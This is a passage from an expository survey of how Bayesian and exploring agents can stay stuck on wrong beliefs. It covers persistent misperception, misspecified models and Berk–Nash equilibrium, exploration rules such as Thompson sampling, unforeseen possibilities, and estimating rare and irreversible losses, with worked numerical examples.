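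The cures depend on knowing the uninformative price, which is easy to find with two curves and much harder with many. Harrison and colleagues also give an example with S-shaped curves in which the myopic seller needs no cure. As its belief shifts, its best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95.

### A correct model and a wrong belief

One might hope that an agent with a wide range of actions would learn from the small adjustments it makes anyway. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that it generally doesn't. Their agent chooses a number x in each period and observes an outcome

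y = α + βx + noise

The intercept α and the slope β are fixed but unknown, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows that the outcome has this form. Its prior is a bell curve over α and β that rules out no combination of values, and it updates by Bayes' rule.

In their advertising case, x is the size of a campaign, y is sales, and the campaign costs x²/2. A firm that estimates the slope at b maximises its expected profit for the period by setting x = b. Suppose the true intercept and slope are both 10. The best campaign is then 10, which brings in sales of 110 at a cost of 50, for a profit of 60. Now suppose the firm believes that the intercept is 26 and the slope is 8, so it overestimates its sales without advertising and underestimates how much advertising adds.

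| Campaign | Sales the firm expects | True average sales | Profit the firm expects | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 90 | 58 | 58 |
| 9 | 98 | 100 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 106 | 110 | 56 | 60 |

The firm chooses 8, expects sales of 90 and gets 90 on average, so it sees no reason to change its belief. It earns 58 per period when it could earn 60. A few periods at 10 would reveal the mistake, but the firm expects each one to cost it 2. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is best given the belief and the belief fits the data the action produces.

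However, random variation in sales keeps shifting the firm's estimates, and therefore its campaign. The firm could learn both unknowns by repeating any two different campaigns often enough. Whether it does learn them depends on how much its campaigns vary in total.

Call the precision of the slope estimate V, which is 1 divided by the variance of the firm's belief about the slope. Let D be the gap between the next campaign and the average of past ones. After many periods, each new observation raises V by about D², so a campaign equal to the past average adds nothing. The observation also moves the slope estimate by about D/V times the noise. Since the firm sets its campaign equal to its slope estimate, the campaign moves by the same amount, and the next gap is roughly

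new gap = D × (1 + noise ÷ V)

The factor in brackets averages 1, but multiplying by it repeatedly makes a typical gap shrink. A gap that grows by half in one period and falls by half in the next ends up at 75% of its starting size (1.5 × 0.5). As the gap shrinks, the data become less informative, so the slope estimate moves less and the next gap is smaller still.

Whether the firm learns the truth depends on how fast the gap shrinks. If the gap starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each period, the squared gaps never add up to more than about 5.3, so the firm stays uncertain forever. If the gap after t periods is 1/√t, the squares add up to infinity and the firm learns the slope exactly. The proof is difficult because the factor gets closer to 1 as V grows, which slows the shrinking. Kaji and colleagues show that the gap still shrinks fast enough for V to stay finite.

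The proof needs two conditions. First, the agent's rule must be smooth when the agent is nearly certain, meaning that a small change in belief produces a proportionately small change in action. The seller whose best price jumps over the uninformative one breaks this condition. Second, the action must respond to changes in belief that the current data cannot test. An intercept of 18 and a slope of 9 also predict sales of 90 at a campaign of 8, so data from that campaign cannot distinguish this belief from 26 and 8. Yet a firm that adopted it would change its campaign to 9. Kaji and colleagues call this condition transversality. If h(a, b) is the action the agent would take if it were certain of the intercept a and slope b, they write the condition as

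h_b ≠ h × h_a

where h_a and h_b are the rates at which h changes with a and with b.

Responding to one's beliefs can prevent learning because the response lets noise shrink the gap, and a small gap generates too little information to widen it again. Kaji and colleagues contrast this with an agent that always tries to bring the predicted outcome to a fixed target. Revising its beliefs without changing the prediction doesn't change its action, and with a prior concentrated near the truth it learns both unknowns with probability close to one. An agent whose rule is constant can also get stuck. For example, a firm that believes the best amount to spend on advertising is more than its budget will always spend up to its cap, and data from that one level of spending cannot reveal the slope.

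For almost every true intercept and slope that meet the conditions, the agent's slope estimate settles on a wrong value with probability one, and the agent can work this out before it starts. A separate theorem shows that an agent that starts with a sufficiently concentrated belief near the wrong values 26 and 8 will stay near them with probability as close to one as desired, even if it isn't certain of either number.

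Kaji and colleagues illustrate the general result by simulating 2,000 advertisers with a vague prior centred on the true values of 10 and 10. The advertisers differed only in the random variation in their sales. After 5,000 periods their estimates had almost stopped changing, and 56% of them overestimated their own baseline while 44% underestimated it.

### Why looking ahead doesn't restore learning

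This advertiser is as short-sighted as the myopic seller, but a firm that values everything its experiments might teach it also ends up with a wrong slope. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* that this happens with probability one for almost every true intercept and slope, at any discount factor below 1.

The main difficulty is that the best plan for such a firm may not be smooth. It may jump between equally good actions or choose among them at random. Kaji and colleagues handle this by showing that, once the firm is fairly certain, every optimal plan stays close to some smooth rule. The distance is at most proportional to the square of the current gap plus the remaining uncertainty about average sales. Deviations that small don't disturb the shrinking process.

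A rough calculation shows when experiments stop being worthwhile for the advertiser. Moving the campaign by d from its usual level costs d²/2 now and adds d² to V, the precision of the firm's belief about the slope. The firm expects its uncertainty about the slope to cost it 1/(2V) per period, so the extra precision saves about d²/(2V²) in every later period. With a discount factor of γ, those savings are together worth γ/(1 − γ) times that amount today. The cost and the benefit are both proportional to d², so the size of the experiment doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. Experiments stop being worthwhile once V exceeds √(γ/(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, that is a precision of about 10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32.

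Impatient firms stop much earlier. Kaji and colleagues simulated near-optimal plans with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true intercept and slope of 1. One group of firms started with a slope estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the truth was only one standard deviation away. After 1,000 periods their median slope estimate was 0.53, at which a firm loses about 7% of the attainable profit.

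### What the unlearned truth costs

One could reply that an agent stops learning exactly when the remaining knowledge is worth less than what it would give up to get it. In the advertising case, an error of e in the slope costs e²/2 per period, so an error of 0.1 costs 0.005 out of 60. The theorems guarantee that the slope estimate will be wrong, but not that the error will be large. A firm with a discount factor of 0.99 that stops experimenting at a precision of 10 expects its ignorance to cost only 0.05 per period.

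The reply is right for a firm whose initial beliefs were reasonable. The firm that believes 26 and 8 loses 2 per period, 40 times as much. A patient firm gets stuck there only if its belief is so concentrated that the true slope lies more than six standard deviations from its estimate. The loss then comes from misplaced confidence, which experience does not remove because the firm's sales forecasts keep coming true.

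The reply is also weaker when the agent chooses between separate options instead of adjusting a quantity. The agent that drops Supplier E loses the full 0.2 on every delivery, and the seller that abandons the better price loses 0.1 of a possible 0.6 on every customer. Neither could get close to the best result by changing its action slightly.

Outside events can restart learning. If the cost of advertising halved, the firm with the wrong belief would double its campaign to 16 and expect sales of 154. It would get 170 on average and would almost certainly notice the difference. Kaji and colleagues assume a stable world in which the agent learns only from its own results, and they accept that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change their conclusions.

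### Rules that keep exploring

An agent can also follow a rule that never stops exploring. Researchers judge such rules by regret, which here means the total value lost compared with an agent that knew the best option from the start. The firm stuck at a campaign of 8 has a regret of 2,000 after 1,000 periods, and its regret keeps growing by 2 per period. Under a good exploration rule, regret grows more slowly than the number of periods, so the average loss per period falls towards zero.

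The upper-confidence-bound rule gives each option a bonus for being unfamiliar. A common version scores an option that the agent has tried n times by round t as

score = average result so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose Supplier E's first delivery is worth −0.5. In round 2 its score is −0.5 + 1.18, or 0.68, which is above A's known value of 0, so the agent tries E again. The bonus of a neglected option keeps growing, so the agent never abandons one for good. If a supplier really is worth −0.5, the agent buys from it about 37 times in the first 100 rounds but only about 74 times in the first 10,000. Its regret is then about 37. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of time, as it does here, for any rule that performs well across all problems of this kind.

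In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis at random each round, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. If the agent believes an option has a 5% chance of being the best, it chooses that option 5% of the time. An advertiser whose estimates were 26 and 8, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for the slope, would vary its campaign by about 0.3 either way, adding about 0.1 to its precision each period. The additions get smaller as it learns, but slowly enough that their total grows without limit, so it eventually finds the true slope.

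Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, show that a seller learning an unknown linear demand curve loses at least on the order of √T over T periods, even under the best pricing rule. Over a hundred times as many periods, this minimum total loss is about ten times as large, and the loss per period is about a tenth as large.

These guarantees are consistent with the results about agents that stop learning. Kaji and colleagues prove that a rule with slowly growing regret achieves the best possible long-run average, which is what an infinitely patient agent maximises. They also prove that, in their model, no rule with a positive chance of learning the truth when their conditions hold is optimal at a discount factor below 1. An agent that maximises discounted expected utility would therefore reject Thompson sampling because it gives up too much utility. The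 agent's designer might still prefer Thompson sampling, particularly if the designer doubts the agent's prior.

The standard guarantees assume that the same options keep coming up, that their average values stay the same, and that there are many more rounds than options. An agent with 10,000 options and 100 rounds is guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantees also assume that the agent survives its experiments and can use what it learned.

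### A prior that forbids exploration

Patience helps the agents above because their experiments cause only limited losses, but it doesn't help an agent that expects an experiment to ruin it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct such a case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward with unlimited computing power.

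The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter build a language in which very short programs describe worlds that give zero reward forever after any departure from that policy. They prove that AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so. They call the resulting prior dogmatic, although it gives every computable environment, including the true one, a positive probability.

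Suppose staying put earns 0.1 per period and moving would earn 1. If the agent gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that moving leads to zero reward forever, and 5% to the truth, it expects moving to earn 0.05 per period and stays put. While it stays, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 95%. A more patient agent would also stay, because it would expect 0.05 from moving and 0.1 from staying in every future period.

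Leike and Hutter chose these priors to make the agent behave badly, and an agent whose prior is based on an ordinary programming language might behave sensibly. But there is no generally accepted test for which languages are ordinary, and the choice matters far more here than it does for pure prediction. A passive observer sees the same data whatever it believes, so enough evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. AIXI's prior affects its actions and therefore which data it sees, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

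Forced exploration would make this agent move. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove that a version of Thompson sampling eventually does about as well, on average, as the best policy would from the agent's current situation. To prove that its regret also grows more slowly than time, they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This agent can test the hypothesis it feared only by moving, and if the hypothesis is true, it cannot recover from the move.

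## Proofs about models that leave something out

Every agent in the last section had the true hypothesis among those it considered, and went wrong for lack of data. But the shop agent that orders too little stock has no hypothesis in which an empty shelf today reduces trade next month, so no amount of data can make it believe this. Statisticians call such a set of hypotheses misspecified, and they have worked out what an agent using Bayes' rule comes to believe instead.

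### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only four hypotheses: that it lands heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, use this example to explain a theorem that Robert Berk proved in 1966. As data accumulate, the agent's probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

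KL = sum over outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and infinite if it rules out something that can happen. For the 60% hypothesis it is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4), or 0.020. It is 0.087 for 30%, 0.144 for 25% and 0.511 for 90%. The agent ends up believing the 60% hypothesis because its divergence is the smallest.

The logarithm appears because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a factor at every flip. Over t flips, the odds of the 60% hypothesis against the 30% hypothesis are multiplied by about e to the power t × (0.087 − 0.020). After 100 flips with 50 heads, they are nearly 800 times their starting value.

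This confidence can lose the agent money. If a bet on heads costs 0.55 and pays 1, the agent expects to gain 0.05 per bet but loses 0.05 on average. After 1,000 bets, it will have seen about 500 heads instead of the 600 its favoured hypothesis predicted, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. The shortfall doesn't reduce the agent's confidence in that hypothesis, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, and the other three fit the data even worse.

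If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. Given enough further flips, the agent will become just as sure of the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

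### When actions shape the data

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, but most agents influence what they observe. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to them. The advertising firm in the last section was stuck in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In general, a pattern of behaviour is one if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Every action in the pattern is optimal given the belief.
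2. The belief gives positive probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the agent's actions in proportion to how often it takes each one.

They proved that, under mild technical conditions, an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite. They also proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

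The shop agent is another example. It always rates tight ordering 0.6 above full ordering, and has to learn how good trade is in general. When it orders tightly, a delivery is worth 6.6 instead of the 9.6 it expected, and the hypothesis that fits best is that local trade has fallen by 3. The agent then values tight ordering at 6.6 and full ordering at 6, although full ordering would really be worth 9. It therefore keeps ordering tightly, and its forecasts come true.

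The best-fitting belief depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent ordered fully, the belief that trade is normal would fit perfectly. But this isn't an equilibrium, because an agent with that belief expects 9.6 from tight ordering and switches to it.

Exploration corrected the agents in the last section, but it does not help here. Suppose someone makes the agent spend half its time on each policy, in spells long enough for trade to adjust. The data from full ordering suggest normal trade and the data from tight ordering suggest a fall of 3, so the agent estimates a fall of 1.5 for both. Its forecasts are now wrong under both policies, and it still thinks that tight ordering is better by 0.6. It has the data to show its mistake, but it cannot learn from them because none of its hypotheses allow trade to depend on the policy.

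A wrong model is sometimes harmful, though not always. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who thinks it is constant. Suppose the average rate rises by 10 percentage points for every 10,000 earned, so someone earning 25,000 pays 25% on average but 50% on the last pound. Suppose also that the worker dislikes the effort of earning an income as much as paying the tax on it. The worker would then do best by earning 25,000. A worker who takes the average rate to be the rate on extra income works too much, earning about 33,300 and ending up about 11% worse off.

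Another worker believes the tax is a fixed charge plus a constant rate on all income. This is also wrong, but the worker learns from random variation in income how tax changes near the chosen income. The fitted rate equals the true average rate on extra income there, so the worker chooses 25,000. To lead to a good choice, a model has to be right about the effect of small changes around the chosen action, but it can be wrong about nearly everything else.

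When an agent's model leaves something out, it can be hard to predict in which direction the omission will change the agent's behaviour. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo examine choices that affect the agent's future situation. In one example, a worker who doesn't realise that layoffs are more likely when jobs are scarce becomes too pessimistic about finding a job and accepts wages that are too low. In another, a seller doesn't realise that a sale today affects the chance of a sale tomorrow, and this mistake does not necessarily raise the seller's prices.

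### Learning that makes things worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, proved that learning can move an agent away from an initially correct belief. Their agent overestimates its own ability and is certain of that estimate. It tries to learn some other fact that affects its results, such as a teammate's ability.

Suppose a manager and a teammate both have an ability of 10, but the manager believes their own ability is 11. The manager decides how much work to delegate, and the right amount equals the teammate's ability. The team's average output is the sum of the two abilities, minus 0.8 for each unit the manager delegates above or below the right amount.

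The manager starts with the correct belief about the teammate, delegates 10 and expects 21, but gets only 20. Because the manager is certain of the 11, the manager blames the teammate. An ability of x explains the result if 11 + x − 0.8 × (10 − x) = 20, which gives x = 9.44. The manager therefore delegates less, which lowers output and seems to confirm that the teammate is weak. The table assumes that the manager keeps each level of delegation until the belief stops changing.

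| Teammate's ability as the manager sees it, and amount delegated | Output the manager expects | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 20 |
| 9.44 | 20.44 | 19.56 |
| 8.95 | 19.95 | 19.16 |
| 8.51 | 19.51 | 18.81 |
| … | … | … |
| 5 | 16 | 16 |

The process stops at 5, where the forecast is correct. An error of 1 about the manager's own ability has led to an error of 5 about the teammate and reduced output by 4. A manager who could not change the delegation would have stopped at 9.44, with output still at 20.

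A larger penalty makes the final belief worse, because each mistaken adjustment lowers output more and the manager has to believe the teammate is even worse to explain the drop. If the penalty were 0.5 per unit instead of 0.8, the manager's estimate of the teammate would stop at 8 and the loss would be only 1. The manager may also give up a good project. If another job were worth 18, this manager would leave once expected output dropped below 18, while a realistic manager would stay with the team and produce 20.

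Underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who believes their own ability is 9 gets better results than expected, concludes that the teammate is better than 10, and delegates too much. Delegating too much lowers output, which limits how far the manager's estimate of the teammate rises. The estimate stops at 10.56, and the loss is 0.44. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this kind of model an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which it underrates itself, while an overconfident agent can lose any multiple of its error.

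Overconfidence is also harmless if only the total of the two abilities matters, for instance when the manager chooses how hard to work. The manager then settles on estimates of 11 and 9, which add up to the correct 20, and chooses the right effort.

Heidhues and colleagues assume that evidence cannot change the manager's belief about ability, but they show that the same error can arise without this assumption. In another version of their model, the agent is initially unsure of its ability and learns about it from feedback, which it reads too favourably. It becomes overconfident and reaches the same wrong belief about the rest of the world. The agent must still fail to recognise some source of error, but that source can be how it reads the feedback instead of its starting belief.

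A small error in an agent's model can leave its beliefs far from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey includes an example from Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which an agent tests its own talent. The chance of good news is the agent's effort times its talent, plus a base rate. The base rate is 21%, but the agent believes it is 20%. The agent's talent is 0.3, and it considers only two values possible, 0.3 and 0.6. It makes less effort as it becomes surer of its talent, because it has less to learn. At an effort of 0.02, the true chance of good news is 21.6%. The agent's model predicts 20.6% if its talent is 0.3 and 21.2% if it is 0.6, so the wrong value fits better. The agent can never settle on the correct value, however small the error in the base rate.

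### Beliefs and actions that never settle

Nyarko (1991) showed in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* that an agent with a wrong model may keep changing its action forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a firm with no costs can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. The firm assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, each outside the range the firm assumes.

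Neither price is an equilibrium. If the firm always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3, which predicts sales of 10 and a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the firm raises its price. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting hypotheses all predict a revenue of between 53 and 60 at a price of 2, so it lowers its price.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed how to predict what such an agent does in the long run from how often it has taken each action, because after enough time these frequencies determine which hypotheses fit best. When the firm has charged 10 more than one time in 36, it believes 2 is the better price, and when it has done so less often, it believes 10 is. The frequency therefore settles at one in 36, while the firm keeps switching between the two prices. This switching costs it only about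 2% of its revenue.

With three actions, even the frequencies can cycle. For example, a farmer might have three crops, each of which attracts its own pest. The farmer thinks the pests come and go regardless of what is in the field. When pest 1 has been the most common, the farmer plants crop 2. This attracts pest 2, so the farmer eventually moves to crop 3, and later back to crop 1. Each spell is longer than the last, because it takes more seasons each time to outweigh the accumulated record.

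Cycles of this kind need at least two unknown quantities. Esponda and colleagues prove that an agent's belief settles with probability one if the agent is learning a single number, each pattern of behaviour has one best-fitting value, and there are finitely many equilibria. The overconfident manager is learning only one number, and Heidhues and colleagues prove convergence for that case by a different method.

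Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a stable action must be the only best action under every belief that best fits its results. If an action meets this condition, the probability that an agent settles on it can be made as near to one as desired by starting the agent close enough to such a belief. Tight ordering meets the condition, since a fall of 3 is the only best fit and tight ordering is the only best response to it. An agent that thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes has some chance of settling on any action that meets the condition, whatever it believed at first, as long as it ruled out none of its hypotheses.

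### When outcomes expose the gap

Bayes' rule identifies the best of the agent's hypotheses but doesn't show whether that hypothesis predicts well. The agent can check this with a test of fit, by working out what the hypothesis predicts and seeing whether the actual results vary around those predictions in the way the hypothesis implies.

The coin bettor and Nyarko's firm would both easily fail such a test. Under its long-run belief, the firm expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price of 10, but it sells 2 on average. It assumes that sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1, so its forecast at that price is typically off by nearly five standard deviations.

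The overconfident manager passes. Heidhues and colleagues prove that if the manager looks back over an unlimited record and works out how much of each result was luck, the luck will have exactly the distribution the manager expected. The manager has only one long-run average to explain, the output when delegating 5, and can match it by adjusting one number, the teammate's ability. The record therefore fits "11 and 5" as well as it fits "10 and 10".

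A different level of delegation would show that the model is wrong. If the manager delegated 10, the model would predict an output of 12, but the team would produce 20. The manager has no reason to try this, because it looks like giving up 4 for nothing. Heidhues and colleagues show that if someone forced the manager to use two levels of delegation repeatedly, even at ever longer intervals, the average error would stay above or below zero for at least one level, and the model would fail the test.

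An agent therefore needs both varied actions and a test. The shop agent varied its actions by alternating between policies, but it had no test, so it adopted a compromise belief. The manager could run a test every day and still learn nothing if the delegation never varied.

A failed test shows that a model is missing something, but not what. An agent with a second model in reserve can do better by comparing how probable each model made the data and switching when the second is far enough ahead. If the coin bettor's second model is "50%", and the bettor switches when the flips are ten times as probable under it as under "60%", switching takes about 113 flips on average. But the same rule doesn't help a manager who has settled at 5, even if the reserve model is true. Both models predict an output of 16 there, so further results can't distinguish between them. The manager's best chance of switching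 was at the start, when the forecast was 21 and the output was 20.

Caution that depends on how well a model fits past data has the same weakness. Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) describes an agent that suspects that all its models are wrong and hedges against this, but hedges less when the models explain past data well. Such an agent in the manager's position would stop hedging, because the manager's forecasts eventually become perfect.

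### Which wrong models survive

A population may correct a mistake that no single agent finds. The manager gets 16 where a realistic manager gets 20, so others may notice and copy the realistic one. In a 2023 model by Drew Fudenberg and Lanzani, each generation of agents learns from the data left by the previous one, and models that earn more become more common. When agents act alone, this selection favours the correct model over models that cause losses, provided that agents with the correct model learn enough to use it. It has no effect on harmless errors, such as the worker's belief in a fixed charge plus a constant tax rate.

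*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) examines agents who meet in pairs and know which kind of model the other uses. It shows that a wrong model can invade a population that uses the right one. In some settings, a wrong model can do this only if the agents who use it learn from data.

For example, suppose that two firms have no costs and that the market price is 12 minus their combined output. If both understand this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose that one firm thinks the price depends only on its own output, falling by 0.5 for each unit it makes, and estimates from experience what the price would be if it made nothing. It ends up producing 6. Its rival, which understands the market, maximises its profit by producing only 3. The price is then 3, as the mistaken firm predicts. The mistaken firm earns 18 instead of 16 because its error commits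 it to a high output, which leads its rival to produce less.

This advantage lasts only while the error is rare. If two competing firms both make the error, each produces 4.8 and earns about 11.5, but a firm with the right model would earn about 13 against a competitor that makes it.

### Possibilities the agent has never conceived

The agents so far have a fixed list of hypotheses. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 gave the standard justification for maximising expected utility with one's own probabilities, thought it absurd to ask anyone to list every possibility in advance. He said that people should apply the theory to "small worlds", the simplified decision problems described in the first section, but admitted he had no general rule for choosing a good one. Inside a small world, Bayes' rule can only move probability between the possibilities already in it.

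Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when the list of possibilities grows. The agent lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

Suppose the shop agent attributes its poor trade to either a weak local economy (60%) or a new competitor (40%). A customer then complains that she stopped coming after finding the shelves empty. If the agent gives this new explanation a probability of 30%, the other two drop to 42% and 28%, still in the ratio of three to two. Full ordering is worth 9 if the new explanation is right and 6 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.9. Tight ordering has an expected utility of only 6.6, so the agent switches to full ordering and soon learns from its results which explanation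 was right.

The rule determines how the old possibilities should share their loss of probability, but not how much the new one should get. In this example, the agent switches only if the new possibility gets more than 20%. At 10%, unless it saw the value of an experiment, it would stay with tight ordering and never test a correct hypothesis, which is the problem described in the last section. The agent can't use its old records to set the probability either, because all three explanations predict the 6.6 it has been getting.

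Keeping the ratios fixed also makes sense only if the discovery provides no evidence about the old possibilities. If the customer adds that she now shops at the new competitor, the agent has learned of a new explanation and received evidence for an old one. It has to assign some probability to the new explanation and then apply Bayes' rule to the rest of what she said.

An agent can prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to agents that expect to discover new possibilities. But "something I haven't thought of" makes no definite predictions, so the agent can't use Bayes' rule to raise or lower its probability in response to results. The agent could decide to raise that probability whenever its model fails a test of fit. In the shop, the model fails no test while the agent keeps ordering tightly,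 and the agent learns of the missing possibility only because a customer complains.

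## Calculations about rare and irreversible losses

An agent can consider a possible loss and still misjudge how likely it is. It learns little about the probability of a rare loss from its own results, and it cannot learn anything after a fatal one.

### Belief and attitude

An agent that takes too large a risk may have a wrong probability or a wrong utility function. The utility function determines how cautious the agent is when it knows the probabilities.

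Suppose an agent has 100 units of money and can bet on a fair coin, gaining 60 on heads and losing 50 on tails. If its utility equals its money, the bet raises its expected utility by 5 and the agent accepts. If its utility is the natural logarithm of its money, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the bet lowers its expected utility from 4.61 to 4.49 and the agent refuses. Both agents know that the coin is fair, so watching more flips would give neither a reason to change its decision. If the owner wanted caution, the utility function of the agent that accepts ranks the options wrongly.

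Now suppose the cautious agent wrongly thinks that tails comes up only 30% of the time. It also accepts, but a hundred flips would normally be enough to expose its mistake, because the coin lands tails so often.

### What a clean record proves

If trials are independent and each has a probability p of a loss, the chance of n trials without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A supplier with a 1% risk per delivery has about a 60% chance of making 50 deliveries without a loss. A supplier with a 0.1% risk has about a 95% chance, so this record is only about 1.6 times as likely from the safer supplier.

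By the rule of three, after n trials without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n. The bound is the risk p at which the probability of n trials without a loss, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. This gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 at this confidence level, an agent needs about 3,000 trials without a loss, and to rule out 1 in a million it needs about 3 million. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 at 99%.

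A safe option can easily fail such a test. The cheap supplier in the shop example is worth using if its risk is below about 0.3%, and it takes roughly 1,000 clean deliveries to establish that. A supplier with a true risk of 0.1% would make 1,000 clean deliveries in a row only 37% of the time.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they also use it to assign a frequency to a side effect that doctors report only after the drug is on sale, which can make the effect look more common than it is. The bound depends mostly on the size of the trials, so if they had 300 patients, the rule gives 1 in 100 even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

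The bound can also be too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a shop hears about only half of its contaminated deliveries, 3,000 apparently clean ones provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would if it heard about every contamination. If contamination comes from floods that happen once in ten years, 3,000 deliveries in a single dry year provide almost no evidence about the long-run risk, because they are not independent trials.

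### Where the estimate comes from

The rule of three gives an upper bound, but the agent needs a single probability to calculate expected utility. When it has seen no losses, that probability depends heavily on its prior. The table shows four agents that see the same deliveries.

| Belief at the start | Estimated risk at the start | After 50 clean deliveries | After 1,000 clean deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
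| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 50% | 1.9% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% (nine chances in ten) or 1% | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| About 0.1%, held as firmly as if from one loss in 1,000 earlier deliveries | 0.10% | 0.095% | 0.05% |
| Zero (99 chances in 100) or 10% | 0.10% | 0.0005% | practically 0 |

The last two agents start with the same estimate and both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but after 50 deliveries their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200.

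If the true risk is 1%, all but the first agent start with estimates that are too low. There is a 60% chance that the first 50 deliveries will all be clean, which would lower those estimates further. A contaminated 51st delivery would then raise them, but not always enough. The third agent's estimate would rise only to 0.19%, and the agent would go on buying.

### When the average misleads

The agent may also have to learn how large its losses are. This is especially hard when the losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

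Suppose an agent has a 90% chance each week of losing 1, a 9% chance of losing 10, a 0.9% chance of losing 100, and so on up to a million, with each loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely as the one before. Each of the seven sizes adds 0.9 to the expected loss, which is therefore 6.3 per week. But over 100 weeks, the agent has a 90% chance of never losing 1,000 or more in a single week, and in that case its average loss is typically about 2.7. Even after 10,000 weeks, or almost 200 years, it has probably never lost 100,000 or more in a single week, and its average is around 4.5. If the sizes continued without limit, the expected loss would be infinite, but the average in any record would be finite.

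A single experiment can cause such a loss. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees a new situation each round and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward can fall by up to L for each unit of distance from them. If very distant situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many exploration rules begin this way, by trying every option once.

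### The bias of survival

Suppose 1,000 agents each take a risk up to 100 times, with a 1% chance of being destroyed each time. About 366 would survive. If the chance were 0.1%, about 905 would survive. Someone who counts the survivors can tell the two risks apart, but a surviving agent that looks only at how often it has been destroyed can't, because the answer is zero in both cases.

It is less clear whether a survivor may treat its own survival as evidence that the risk is low. A straightforward use of Bayes' rule implies that it may, because survival is more likely when the risk is low. The opposing argument is that nobody can observe their own destruction, so observing survival is unsurprising at any level of risk.

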